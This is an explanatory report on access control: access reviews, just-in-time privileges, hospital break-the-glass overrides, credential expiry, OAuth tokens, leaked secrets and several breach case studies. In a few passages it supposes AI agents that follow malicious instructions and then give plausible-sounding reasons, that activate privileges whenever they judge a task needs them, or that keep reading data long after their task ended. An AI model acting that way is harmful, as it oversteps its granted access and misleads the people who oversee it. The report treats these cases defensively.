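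The payment-card standard already requires companies to remove or disable accounts within 90 days of inactivity, according to WithPCI's *Inactive user accounts are removed or disabled within 90 days of inactivity*. This rule depends on use and needs no reviewer's judgement. Assessors can test the result as well as the paperwork by comparing accounts with their last login dates. But the rule applies to whole accounts, so an employee who logs in regularly can keep rights she never uses.

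Clearer review screens save time more than they improve accuracy. Jaferian and colleagues designed an interface called AuthzMap after concluding that reviewers need to know about users, their jobs, their rights and the history of those rights. They compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. AuthzMap made people more efficient in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another. Jaferian's *User-centered design of identity and access management systems* reports the same gains but gives the number of participants as 430.

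Faster reviews can still reduce excess access if the organisation uses the saved time to hold more of them. In Baumer and colleagues' experiment, preselecting "keep" cut review time by 24%. At that speed, reviewers could complete about a third more reviews with the same total effort, and excess access would peak about a quarter lower if they stayed equally careful. They might not, because frequent reviews are one of the things that tire them.

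A system could also preselect an answer for each right separately, according to whether the right seems necessary. Baumer and colleagues estimated the effect by regrouping their data according to whether the preselected answer happened to be correct. Their averages imply that participants caught about 80% of excess rights when the suggestions were correct and 74% when they were wrong. The participants evidently didn't just follow the suggestions. That limits the harm from bad advice, but it also means they kept a fifth of the excess rights even when the system had already selected "revoke" for all of them. Tired reviewers with thousands of decisions might follow suggestions more readily, as several of the ten specialists feared.

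Another proposal is to replace some of the large campaigns with small reviews when something changes. NIST already tells organisations to coordinate account management with their procedures for people who leave or transfer. A manager who receives the list on the day somebody leaves her team only has to review one person, whose work she knows, and can end all the rights that went with the old job in one decision. Kern and colleagues propose automatic triggers of this kind, including one for rights that nobody has reviewed for a year. The specialists in Baumer and colleagues' study expected that splitting reviews into meaningful groups would help with all five difficulties. This is expert opinion, though, and neither study measured how many more excess rights such reviews would find.

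Baumer and colleagues suggest limiting some reviews to new or changed rights, which would shorten the lists but miss the old rights that people keep when they change jobs. A review on the day of a transfer can't remove old rights that the employee still needs for another two months. The company should give those rights an end date during the review so that nobody has to come back to them later.

Organisations can also look for reviewers who don't take the task seriously. In the experiment, the six participants who finished in six minutes or less averaged 77.1% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for all participants. Review time didn't predict quality overall, so it is useful only for spotting extreme cases. Participants' opinions of their own performance correlated fairly well with their accuracy, at about 0.6. Organisations could also ask reviewers how well they think they did, but an employee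 who has rubber-stamped a list has more reason to lie than an anonymous student.

Reviewers can easily get around a requirement to explain their decisions. One specialist required reviewers to write a note for each access right, and one reviewer typed question marks into every box.

Groll's group found the 30 wrong approvals with a subtler method. Their software builds a statistical model of each reviewer from that person's decisions. To check one reviewer's approval, it uses the models of all the others to predict whether they would have kept the access right. The first version failed because nearly all the decisions in the data were approvals, so almost every model predicted keeping almost everything. The researchers then gave more weight to models of reviewers who had decided many similar cases, and the software flagged an approval when less than 60% of the weighted vote supported it.

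The software examined more than 36,000 decisions and made 33 findings, 30 of them correct. If 22.8% of the rights in that application were excess, reviewers had missed nearly 7,900, and the software found 0.4% of those. A less strict setting would have found more, but with more false alarms. Because the method learns what is normal from the reviewers, it can find one careless person among careful colleagues, but it will miss an unneeded right that they all approve.

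The findings were still useful to the company because they exposed faults in its procedures. The four rights of the two former employees, for example, showed that system administrators weren't being told when people left. Fixing that could prevent the same mistake in every later campaign.

### Rights that remain after a careful review

Reviewers can only revoke access that is on their lists. One of Kern and colleagues' interviewees described departments that set up applications without telling the central IT team, which then didn't know what access people had there. The same interviewee said that software for copying data between systems had malfunctioned, causing errors that went unnoticed for some time. To keep their project manageable, Kern and colleagues left several groups out of their inventory of the financial company, including orphan accounts, which no longer have a known owner,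 and applications that manage their own permissions. Such gaps are common in a first inventory, but while these accounts and applications stay off the list, excess rights in them can build up like the never-recognised rights in the model.

Revocation decisions also have to be carried out. Groll's study counts 887 decisions to revoke but doesn't track whether the company then removed the rights. If administrators carried out only 80% of such decisions, a catch rate of 5% would become a removal rate of 4%, and the excess would settle at a level 25% higher. The effect would be worse if the failures always occurred in the same applications, because reviewers could then revoke the same rights every quarter without removing any. An organisation can find such failures by taking a new inventory after the campaign and checking it for the revoked rights.

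Even that check can mislead if it looks only for the entry that the reviewer revoked. An employee may have the right to read a folder both directly and through her department's role, in which case she can still read it after the direct assignment is removed. Kern and colleagues' case study shows how common this can be. In a first round of cleanup, they deleted empty roles and redundant assignments, which cut the company's total by about 254,000 assignments, or 7%. The number of distinct rights that people had stayed at 2,531,585, as intended, because the aim was to simplify the records. But a company that judged its access reviews by the number of assignments removed could report a 7% reduction without anyone losing access.

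## Does just-in-time access end standing privilege?

Just-in-time access can make a powerful right usable for about 99% less time, and each grant ends without anyone having to revoke it. However, people and programs can still turn the right on again. Just-in-time access therefore protects well against accidents and against thieves who can't make a request, but much less against an intruder or a misdirected AI agent whose requests are granted.

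### One hour with a database

Suppose an administrator has to repair a damaged table in a customer database. Her company's security team has already put her on a list of people who may become database administrators. This makes her *eligible*, meaning she can ask for the role but can't yet open the database. The team also set conditions, such as an eight-hour limit and a written reason.

At ten o'clock she opens the access tool, selects the role, requests one hour and enters the number of the fault report. The tool confirms that she is eligible and requires her to prove her identity again, for instance with her phone. The request then goes to either an automated rule or a colleague for approval. A rule might approve it within a second if the fault report is open and has her name on it. A colleague might take five minutes, or longer if they are away.

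After approval, the tool activates the role and she can start work. An hour later it withdraws the role automatically. If the database checks rights only at login, the tool also has to close her open connection, or she can keep working. A log shows who asked for what and why, who or what approved it, and when the access began and ended. It doesn't show what she did in between, which the database has to log itself.

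In this design, her account and its link to the role exist all week, but the link has no effect until she activates the role.

Some tools instead create a new database account with a random password, give it to the user and delete it an hour later. Between tasks there is no administrator account for anyone to steal. But the tool needs a permanent right to create administrator accounts, so the company still has one very powerful standing privilege. If a deletion fails, the account remains without an owner, and access reviews easily miss such accounts.

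Cloud services often issue a temporary credential for a permanent role. The role always has all its rights, and only the credential expires. This arrangement suits software, but as with automatic renewal, a program that can get a new credential at any time has standing access in practice.

### Two hours out of 168

An administrator who needs a role for two hours a week can use it for all 168 hours if she holds it permanently. With just-in-time access, she can use it for only two hours, or about 1.2% of the time. In a company with 50 such administrators, the average number of powerful accounts at any moment would fall from 50 to 0.6.

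That helps prevent accidents, since a destructive command that she types into the wrong window will fail in the other 166 hours. It also helps against theft. IBM's *What is just-in-time access?* explains that a thief who steals the credentials of somebody with always-on permissions gets the same permissions, and can use them to move from one system to another. A thief who has only her password, and can't pass the identity check for a request, would usually be unable to open the database.

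The 1.2% is the chance that an intruder who tries once, at a random moment, finds the role active, but many intruders can wait. If the administrator does her two hours in one block each week, an intruder who stays in her account for a day has about a 15% chance of being there while the role is active, and one who stays for a week is certain to be. If she works in four half-hour sessions spread evenly over the week, the one-day intruder's chance rises to 58%, even though the role is still active for only two hours. With temporary accounts, he would also have to steal each new password.

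An intruder who can request privileges himself has nearly the same power as with a standing right if a rule approves his requests automatically. The same is true of an AI agent that may activate any role on its list whenever it judges that a task requires one. To know what such an agent can reach, a security team has to look at every role on the list, including the inactive ones.

### Eligibility accumulates too

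The list of people eligible for just-in-time access grows for the same reasons that standing access does. An administrator who has moved to another team may not remember that she is still on the list.

If the organisation in the earlier model turns its peak of 600 excess rights into eligibilities, its count of excess standing rights falls to zero, but the same people can still reach the same systems with one extra step. If 10 more unneeded eligibilities arrive each month and nobody removes any, there will be 1,800 after ten years, while reports on standing access will still look excellent. Managers may also be more willing to make somebody eligible than to grant a permanent right, because eligibility seems harmless. Unneeded eligibilities would then accumulate faster than the old excess rights did.

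Eligibility therefore needs its own reviews or expiry dates. Reviewers should find it easier to judge than standing access, because every use starts with an activation and all activations are in one log. A company could let eligibilities lapse automatically, after a warning, if nobody has used them for a year, except those kept for emergencies. This wouldn't catch a role that a program activates every night even though nobody uses the program's output anymore.

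### Long requests and quick approvals

An administrator who doesn't know how long a repair will take has little reason to ask for one hour if the tool offers eight. With two one-hour jobs a week, she would hold the role for 16 hours (9.5% of the week) instead of two. She also has a reason to ask for the broadest role, since it saves her a second request if a narrower one isn't enough. Companies can discourage both by making one hour the default, making extensions easy, and offering narrower roles.

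Approvers have their own reasons to grant requests readily. Bartsch (2012), in *Broadening the Scope of Security Usability from the Individual to the Organizational*, analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company in Europe about its security rules. The interviewees were discussing ordinary permission requests, but approvers of just-in-time requests make much the same decision. In 17 passages, interviewees described decisions that nobody had thought through. Some approvers checked only formalities, such as whether the applicant had completed a training course, and not whether she needed the access. Others had no policy to guide them. A few described how emotionally hard it was to refuse a colleague, who might ask why they were being so difficult.

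Just-in-time access multiplies approval decisions. A permanent right needs one approval, but a role that somebody uses twice a week needs about 100 a year. Fifty administrators with such a role would make about 5,200 requests a year, or 20 every working day, and nearly all of those requests would come from trustworthy colleagues. An approver who hardly ever sees a bad request will probably stop looking for one, and AI agents could send many more requests than people do.

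Many companies leave routine approvals to rules for this reason. Automating approvals avoids fatigue, but a rule can check only what its writer thought of. If a rule requires an open fault report, an intruder or agent that can open fault reports can satisfy it.

Bartsch's interviews also suggest a trade-off between speed and care. To get access to the company's older shared folders, employees filled in a form that needed approval from their line manager and another decision-maker. For its newer SharePoint sites, they clicked a link that emailed the person in charge of the documents. Interviewees mentioned procedural problems and their effects 59 times for shared folders and 29 times for SharePoint. They mentioned problems with the decisions themselves 9 times for shared folders and 23 times for SharePoint. The interviewees were volunteers at one company, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

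### When emergencies become routine

Hospitals have for many years used a form of just-in-time access that needs no approver. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) explains that care is often unpredictable and that in a crisis the need for information comes before privacy. Many patient record systems therefore have an override called "break the glass", which lets a doctor or nurse who lacks permission open a record immediately by giving a reason. The hospital can investigate afterwards.

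*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital whose record system relied heavily on such exceptions. It concluded that staff used them too often, and in too many places, for them to count as exceptions. *Review of the ACSAC, the Annual Security Applications Conference* (Haigh, Payne and Epstein, 2007) reports that about 25% of accesses went through the exception mechanism and that these were concentrated in certain wards.

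At that rate, the log was far too large to audit for misuse, Rostad and Edsberg found, and many of the reasons recorded in it were preset or uninformative. The informative ones showed what access the staff regularly needed and didn't have. A high override rate can therefore mean that the ordinary rules don't fit the work, and it isn't proof of abuse.

In *Log analysis of human computer interactions regarding Break The Glass accesses*, Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013) compared logs from before and after a large hospital in Porto introduced an override for genetic reports. Portuguese law restricts genetic information to a defined group of health professionals, but the hospital's record system had let other staff open the reports too. From May 2009, anyone outside the group saw a warning about the law and the possible consequences, and had to choose or write a reason before continuing.

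| | November 2007 to April 2009 | May 2009 to December 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic reports in the system | 2,875 | 7,774 |
| Reports opened by authorised staff | 159 | 567 |
| Reports opened by other staff | 842 | 3,071 |
| Attempts that other staff abandoned at the warning | no warning yet | 2,537 |

Staff outside the group abandoned 45% of their attempts after seeing the warning, but they still accounted for 84% of all successful accesses in both periods. Their attempts rose from about 47 a month to about 127, roughly in line with the number of reports. The warning seems to have stopped people at the last step without making them less likely to try.

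The true effect may be smaller than 45%, because some people may have closed the warning and tried again. Of those who gave up, 93% closed the browser instead of pressing the button for not viewing the report. In the first two years, one of the three heaviest users of the override abandoned 67 attempts and completed another 67. The study also had no comparison group and no way to tell whether the abandoned attempts were snooping or doctors giving up on information they needed.

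The reasons staff gave suggest that many overrides had little to do with emergencies. Staff selected urgency for 40% of overrides, and for another 27% they selected that they belonged, or ought to belong, to the authorised group. They wrote their own reason for the remaining third, and in about half of those cases they wrote that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. A doctor who orders a test normally needs to see the result.

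Ferreira and colleagues recommend that the hospital review and update its rules on who may see genetic reports. If ordering a test automatically gave the doctor access to its result, overrides would become rarer and each would be more worth investigating. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* similarly concludes that access rules should follow the process of care.

### Ways around a slow request

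People who can't get access officially often get it some other way. Of the 118 employees in Bartsch's study, 75 raised problems with permissions, and the interviews contained 58 mentions of workarounds. Password sharing was the most common, with 21 mentions. Employees also emailed documents to colleagues or gave them copies on CD, and some used private devices to reach information that was unavailable at work. Teams sometimes kept spare accounts for new temporary staff.

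Most of these employees wanted to follow the rules and felt uneasy about breaking them. They broke them because requesting access took a lot of effort and sometimes took months. Delay was a particular problem when they needed access only briefly. *How users bypass access control*, the published paper on the same interviews, notes that the people who make security decisions often don't see such problems.

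Just-in-time access could reduce these workarounds or encourage them, depending on how long approval takes. If it takes seconds, asking for access is easier than borrowing a password. If it takes a day, people have to wait before every task instead of only once, as they would for permanent access.

Workarounds also cancel some of the benefits. When two people share an account, the log records one person's actions under the other's name. A colleague who was emailed a document can still read it after the sender's access ends. An employee who has had to wait too often for access may ask for it permanently "just in case", and a manager tired of complaints may agree.

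### A record and a chance to refuse

Defenders of just-in-time access can reply that even a successful intruder has to request access, which leaves a record and gives the company a chance to refuse. If a request for full control of a database comes at three in the morning from the account of an administrator who is on holiday, an alert approver can stop the attack before it starts. If the account had standing access, the company might not notice the intruder until the damage was done.

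The results from Porto support this to some extent, because a warning stopped many attempts even though nobody had to approve them. But the people warned were identifiable employees who could get into trouble. A thief using somebody else's account has much less to fear from a warning, and an AI agent may not react to one as a doctor would. Making them request access helps only if a person or a well-designed rule denies the request, or if somebody reads the log in time.

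Software may be able to search logs that are too large for people to read. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) simulated a year of record access at a hospital with 53 employees, including emergency overrides and intruders with stolen credentials. With three of the methods tested, 99.8% of the activity flagged as malicious was malicious. The simulated intruders were easier to find because they opened more records than legitimate users and often ignored the normal workflow. An intruder who makes a few requests with plausible reasons would be much harder to find.

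Even complete logs of what software does can be difficult to interpret. *AI Adoption Forces Trade-Off Between Speed and Identity Security* (THE Journal, 2026) reports a survey by Delinea, a company that sells access controls, in which 80% of organisations said they couldn't always tell why a software account had performed a privileged action. Requiring programs to give a reason with each request would help only partly, because an ordinary program would send whatever its developer wrote in advance, and an AI agent that had followed a malicious instruction could give a reason that sounds sensible.

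### Results from organisations that removed standing access

CyberArk, another seller of access controls, reported in January 2026 that only 1% of organisations had fully implemented just-in-time access for privileged accounts. That figure leaves out organisations that use it for only some of their systems. According to SecurityBrief, the survey covered 500 professionals in the United States, 91% of whom said that at least half of their privileged access was always on.

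CyberArk's survey also suggests why progress is slow, with 63% of respondents admitting that employees bypass controls to work faster. MSSP Alert, reporting on the same research, writes that users see standing privilege as a safeguard for production systems, the ones customers depend on. Pressure to adopt AI may also contribute. Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026) found that risk managers often loosen identity controls so that their companies don't fall behind in adopting it.

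Microsoft lists just-in-time access among the identity measures in its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. In 2024, according to TechTarget, the company said it had eliminated 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants (separate customer-style environments in its cloud). These figures come from a clean-up of things nobody was using, so they provide little evidence about just-in-time access.

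Practical 365 quotes a Microsoft progress report as saying the company had "significantly reduced" the number of people in administrator roles in its engineering system. If that includes people who were only eligible for those roles, the change is more valuable than shortening activations, because fewer people can obtain administrator access at all. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their target, three that are close and twelve with significant progress. These totals measure how much of the programme Microsoft has carried out, not how many attacks it prevented.

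Evidence about breaches is weaker still. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that wants just-in-time access to become standard, cites a Verizon report in which nearly 80% of data breaches involved credential misuse. That figure doesn't measure how many of those breaches just-in-time access would have prevented. In a survey of 4,000 IT and security leaders by the vendor Keeper Security, 49% of organisations with privileged access management reported fewer incidents of privilege misuse, according to BetaNews' *Privileged access management is key to enterprise defense*. But privileged access management covers much more than just-in-time access, and people who have bought a product may be inclined to believe it works.

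None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison of breaches or excess access with and without just-in-time access, so it can't show how large the effect is. A big company could learn more by introducing it in randomly chosen teams first. The company would have to count unneeded eligibilities as well as standing rights, or the new system would look successful even if everyone could still get access to everything.

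## What does credential expiry remove, and what does it leave?

Expiry reliably disables passwords, keys and tokens that nobody renews, including those their owners have forgotten or leaked. But the permissions behind a credential usually remain, so anyone who can get a new credential keeps the same access. The amount of excess access that expiry removes therefore depends mostly on what renewal requires.

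### An hourly token and the token behind it

Suppose a saleswoman connects a scheduling assistant to her work calendar. The assistant sends her to the calendar provider's login page, where she signs in and agrees to let the assistant read her calendar. The provider records her consent and issues the assistant two tokens, which allow only the operations she agreed to, called the *scope*. The *access token* works for an hour, and the assistant sends it with every request to the calendar. The *refresh token* may work for months, or until somebody revokes it, and only serves to get the next access token. Many online services connect to one another this way, using a standard called OAuth.

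After an hour, the calendar rejects the access token. The assistant then sends its refresh token to the provider, which checks that her consent still stands and issues another access token, all without her noticing. If she stops using the assistant in March but never disconnects it, the assistant can keep renewing its access in the background. Over the next year, up to 8,760 access tokens expire, and the assistant can still read her calendar.

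Short-lived access tokens are still useful because they make revocation take effect sooner. In many systems, the calendar accepts any access token that has a valid signature and has not expired, without checking whether the user still consents. If the saleswoman disconnects the assistant five minutes after it received a one-hour token, the provider will refuse the next refresh, but the current token will work for another 55 minutes. If access tokens lasted a month, the assistant could read her calendar for nearly a month after she disconnected it.

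Some providers also rotate refresh tokens, cancelling each one when the assistant uses it and issuing a replacement. If a thief copies a refresh token, the thief and the assistant will eventually both try to use it. The provider can't tell which is genuine, so it cancels all the tokens that came from that consent, and the user has to log in again. Rotation does little to protect forgotten connections, because if the assistant has shut down, only the thief is refreshing and the provider never sees the same token used twice.

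| Measure | The old credential | The access right |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry without renewal | Stops at a set time | Stays on record, but the holder needs a new credential to use it |
| Expiry with automatic renewal | Stops at a set time | Stays usable without a break |
| Rotation | Stops once the replacement is in use | Stays usable |
| Revoking the credential | Stops early | Stays on record, as with expiry |
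| Revoking the access right | May still work for logging in | Ends |

Even a credential that isn't renewed stays valid until its set expiry time, whether or not anyone still needs it. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, gives the example of an employee's AI agent that read customer data on day 45. Its task had ended on day 10 and the employee had left on day 30, but its token was valid for 90 days. Expiry would have stopped the agent 80 days after anyone last needed its access.

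### Expiry dates and revocation lists

A credential can carry an expiry date, so any service with a clock can enforce the date. Revocation works only if notice of it reaches every service that accepts the credential.

A browser uses a web certificate to confirm that an encryption key belongs to the domain name in the address bar. A company called a certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. If somebody steals the key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but the browser then has to find out by checking a published list or querying an online service while the page loads.

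The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, argues in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) that certificate revocation works poorly. According to the ballot, the online services for checking whether a certificate has been revoked can be slow or fail to answer, they raise privacy concerns, and authorities don't always revoke certificates on time, even when the rules require it within 24 hours. The ballot calls browsers' enforcement of expiry dates "incredibly reliable" by comparison. It cuts the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47. All four browser makers and 25 authorities voted for it, five authorities abstained, and no one voted against it.

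The maximum lifetime of a TLS certificate falls to 200 days in March 2026, 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*). *47-Day TLS Certificates* (Hicks, 2026) confirms that the 200-day limit is in force. DigiCert, which sells certificates, explains the 47 days as one long month of 31 days, plus half of a 30-day month, plus a day to spare. The final limit therefore suits a monthly renewal routine and is not based on how fast thieves use stolen keys.

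The ballot also cites reasons other than stolen keys for shortening certificate lifetimes. A certificate records what was true on the day it was issued, which can change. Someone who sells a domain, for example, may keep a certificate that lets them impersonate the buyer's site. Certificate authorities also issue some certificates by mistake, and a shorter lifetime limits the damage.

The ballot also cuts how long an authority may rely on an earlier proof that the applicant controls the domain, from 398 days to 10. Under the final limits, a certificate can remain valid for at most 57 days after the last check, down from 796. Renewal will then include a new check of what the certificate certifies. But that check covers only control of the domain, so an abandoned server whose renewal program is still running will pass it every month.

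### Leaked secrets that still work

Programmers call passwords, keys and tokens *secrets*, and they often leave them in code by accident. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* is the largest regular count of leaked secrets. It found about 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian sells software for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits when the problem looks serious.

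GitGuardian also retests secrets that it had confirmed as working. Of those it found in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. The January 2026 share was 66% for secrets found in 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025.

If the four groups are comparable, about a quarter of leaked secrets stop working within a year or so, and only another 13 in 100 stop over the following three years. Owners who notice a leak seem to deal with it early, and hardly anyone deals with the rest later. During 2025, roughly one in twelve of the surviving 2022 secrets stopped working. At that rate, half of those left would still work nearly eight years from now.

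GitGuardian can test only the kinds of secret for which it has built a check, and it estimates that about 10% of working secrets give access to nothing important. Its website labels the secrets that stopped working as "rotated", but a failed login doesn't show why they stopped, and some may have expired or been cancelled along with the whole account. The figure for secrets that still work is less ambiguous, because a secret that works after four years had no effective expiry date within that time.

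GitGuardian attributes the delay to fear of breaking things. A team may have copied the same key into several code repositories, a build system and a container image (a packaged program ready to run), and shared it with another company. Nobody knows everything that relies on the key, so leaving it active is the safest choice in the short term. Taking down the leaked copy doesn't disable the key. GitGuardian found credentials in container stores that companies had left public by mistake, and some still worked after the companies closed the stores.

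Web certificates expire, so their leaked keys offer a comparison with other secrets. GitGuardian and Google examined a million leaked private keys and matched about 45,000 (4.5%) to trusted web certificates. About half of the matched keys belonged to a valid certificate when they leaked. By September 2025, only 2,600 of the certificates were still valid. If each key had one certificate, about 12% of the certificates that were valid when their keys leaked were still valid, compared with 64% to 77% of other secrets.

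The owners had little to do with this. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 warnings to 600 organisations, got replies to fewer than 10%, and finally had the certificate authorities revoke the remaining certificates. The comparison is rough, since the leaks happened at different times and authorities may have revoked some certificates earlier, but the gap is very large. However, if an operator renews a certificate and keeps the old key, each renewal makes the leaked key useful again.

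AI tools add to the number of leaked secrets. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, and 2,117 of them still worked when found. Setup guides for popular tools had told users to put keys directly in those files. Secrets also appeared in 3.2% of code changes written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. But for much of the year the Claude Code changes were about twice as long as others, which could explain most of the difference.

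### When people have to invent the replacement

A forced password change is a form of expiry in which the user chooses the new credential. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested whether it locks out someone who knows the old password. They obtained hashed passwords from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which required a new password every three months. They cracked about 31,000 of the passwords, which let them study 7,752 of the accounts.

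For each account, the researchers tried to turn an old password into a later one with small edits, such as replacing a 1 with a 2, capitalising a letter or moving a symbol to the other end. Their program learned which edits to try first from four-fifths of the accounts, and they tested it on the remaining fifth. It found 41% of the later passwords, taking under three seconds each on average.

An intruder can make that many guesses only against something like a stolen encrypted file, because a login page may lock the account after a few mistakes. With a list of 50 edits, the program still found 17% of the passwords, using an average of fewer than five guesses each. With a limit of five guesses, it got into 13% of accounts. People who had edited an old password once tended to do it again, and for them the unlimited version succeeded 63% of the time.

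These percentages leave out accounts where the researchers couldn't crack any usable password, and those users may have been more careful. Even if none of the excluded accounts were vulnerable, the 41% would fall only to about 31%. But most of the new passwords resisted this method, so the changes must have locked out some intruders. Zhang and colleagues thought a larger set of edits would find many more of them. They suggested that organisations might drop expiry and ask for much stronger passwords instead.

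NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* now forbids services that follow it from making users change passwords periodically, but requires them to force a change when there is evidence that a password is compromised. A stolen password that used to work for at most three months may now work until somebody notices the theft. NIST's rule is still reasonable for passwords, because the old limit often didn't shorten a thief's access in practice, and it made users change their passwords four times a year.

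The result doesn't apply to tokens and keys, because a computer generates them at random and knowing the last one doesn't help a thief guess the next. To keep access after one expires, the thief needs whatever the program uses to renew it.

### Three intrusions

In May 2023, a China-based group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department. The group had a stolen signing key, which Microsoft's login system used to mark tokens as genuine. Anyone with such a key can make new tokens whenever the old ones expire, so expiry dates don't keep them out.

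The key used in the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service was seven years old. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 MEO Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel. Staff replaced keys of this type by hand, but stopped altogether in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to that process. Microsoft had no automatic alert to tell the responsible teams about old keys. A second flaw let the key, which was meant for consumer accounts, open business email as well. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

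Nobody knows how the group got the key. Microsoft believes, without direct evidence, that the theft goes back to a break-in between April and August 2021. If so, retiring the key on schedule would have made it useless before anyone stole it, although the group might have taken a newer one instead. Other companies also fail to retire credentials on time. Among GitGuardian's customers, 60.4% of the problems its software flagged were secrets still in use well past when they should have been replaced.

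In October 2023, an intruder broke into the identity company Okta and took thousands of credentials for the systems of Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, write that Cloudflare meant to replace all of them but missed one token and three accounts meant for software. Staff wrongly believed these four were unused.

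The intruder tried the four credentials in mid-November and got into Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug tracker and code store, viewing 120 repositories. One credential had administrator rights, which the intruder used to create another account. Cloudflare later replaced more than 5,000 credentials and spent over a month on the clean-up.

Cloudflare's belief that nothing used these credentials was a good reason to revoke them. Revoking them would have done no harm if the belief had been right. Because it was wrong, some program would probably have stopped working, and Cloudflare would have found its mistake in October. Rotation requires somebody to install the new credential wherever a program needs it, so skipping a credential that nothing uses seems to save work, but revoking it requires no installation.

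In the third case, thieves stole tokens that companies had entrusted to a supplier. Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites, and customers connect it to services such as Salesforce, where they keep their sales records. The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025) reports that the thieves took refresh tokens as well as access tokens, and that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. With the refresh tokens, the thieves could get new access tokens when the hourly ones expired.

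Intruders were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From 8 to at least 18 August, they used stolen Drift tokens to copy customers' data. Krebs (2025) notes that on 20 August Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens, but didn't tell them the tokens had been stolen. Revocation therefore began after most of the known copying was over. On 28 August, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) warned that the thieves had also taken tokens for other services, and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially stolen.

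A customer with strict expiry rules for its own employees might still have lost data, because these tokens were on another company's servers. Kolhe, who works at Okta, writes that many of the tokens were months old. To reduce the risk beforehand, a customer would have had to list its suppliers' connections and disconnect those it no longer used.

### How quickly thieves act

Expiry helps against theft only if the credential expires before the thief has finished using it. Cloudflare reported that the intruder used one token from Okta to enter its systems on 18 October, the date it gives for the Okta compromise. The four overlooked credentials were stolen in the same compromise, but the intruder didn't try them until 14 November, 27 days later. In the Drift case, the gap between theft and use was at least five weeks if the thieves took the tokens by the end of June, though the accounts don't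 give an exact date for the theft.

The table shows what various expiry periods would do against a 27-day delay if the theft happens at a random point in the credential's life and the thief can't renew it.

| Expiry period | Average time left at theft | Chance that it still works 27 days later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 0% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 0% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 10% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 70% |
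| 398 days | 199 days | 93% |

An expiry period of a week or less would have stopped the November intrusion, even if nobody knew which credentials Cloudflare had missed. It probably wouldn't have stopped the use of the token on the day of the theft. Even an hour is long enough for a program to make many requests. At 100 requests a second, the rate in Parakhin's example, a thief could make 180,000 requests with a credential that had 30 minutes left.

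Defenders also cannot assume that thieves will stay slow. These intruders had credentials that lasted for months and no particular reason to hurry. If most stolen tokens expired within an hour, thieves would have more reason to write programs that use them immediately.

Revoking access can stop an intruder sooner than waiting for a one-hour token to expire, but only after somebody has noticed the intrusion. On 23 November, an automatic alert reached Cloudflare's security team two minutes after the intruder added a software account to a group of administrators. The team disabled the account 35 minutes later, nine days after the intruder's first attempts. Expiry is most valuable before detection, when nobody knows there is anything to revoke.

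### Tokens that allow less

A narrow scope limits the damage a thief or a misdirected agent can do before a token expires. If the scheduling assistant's token can only read one calendar, a thief can't use it to delete appointments or read email.

Programs can also narrow a token before passing it on, which security engineers call *attenuation*. Suppose a planning agent has a token that lets it read and write code for an hour, and it needs a helper agent to read one folder. It gives the helper a token that only allows reading that folder and expires after ten minutes. The helper can narrow this token further for another program but can't widen it.

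One design, called a macaroon, achieves this with a chain of signatures. The service that issues the first token computes its signature from a secret key. To add the restriction "read only", the planning agent computes a new signature from the old signature and the text of the restriction. It then gives the helper the restriction and the new signature, and keeps the old one. The planning agent can do all this without contacting the service. When the helper makes a request, the service repeats the calculation from its secret key to check that no restriction is missing. The helper can't remove a restriction, because it would need the earlier signature and can't work that out from the new one.

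Attenuation guarantees that each token allows no more than the one it came from, but it doesn't limit what a helper can collect from different sources. A helper that gets a narrow token from each of 20 other agents may end up with wide access, and short expiry periods are what limit the total in that case. The planning agent also keeps its own full token, so an intruder who takes over that agent gets all the access the token allows.

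Many tokens grant far too much access from the start. GitGuardian's researchers found that a flaw in Smithery, a service that hosts tools for AI agents, exposed one such token. An attacker could have used it to run programs on more than 3,000 hosted tool servers and reach the secrets of thousands of customers.

Developers have understandable reasons to ask for more access than they need. The maker of the scheduling assistant doesn't know which features will be popular, and adding a permission later means showing users a second consent page, which some will refuse. As with other access, users complain when a program has too little, but not when it has too much. Some services offer only a few coarse scopes, so a program that needs to change one file has to ask for access to every file. OAuth lets a program request a narrower access token when it refreshes, but if the program doesn't specify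 a scope, the new token covers everything the user originally agreed to.

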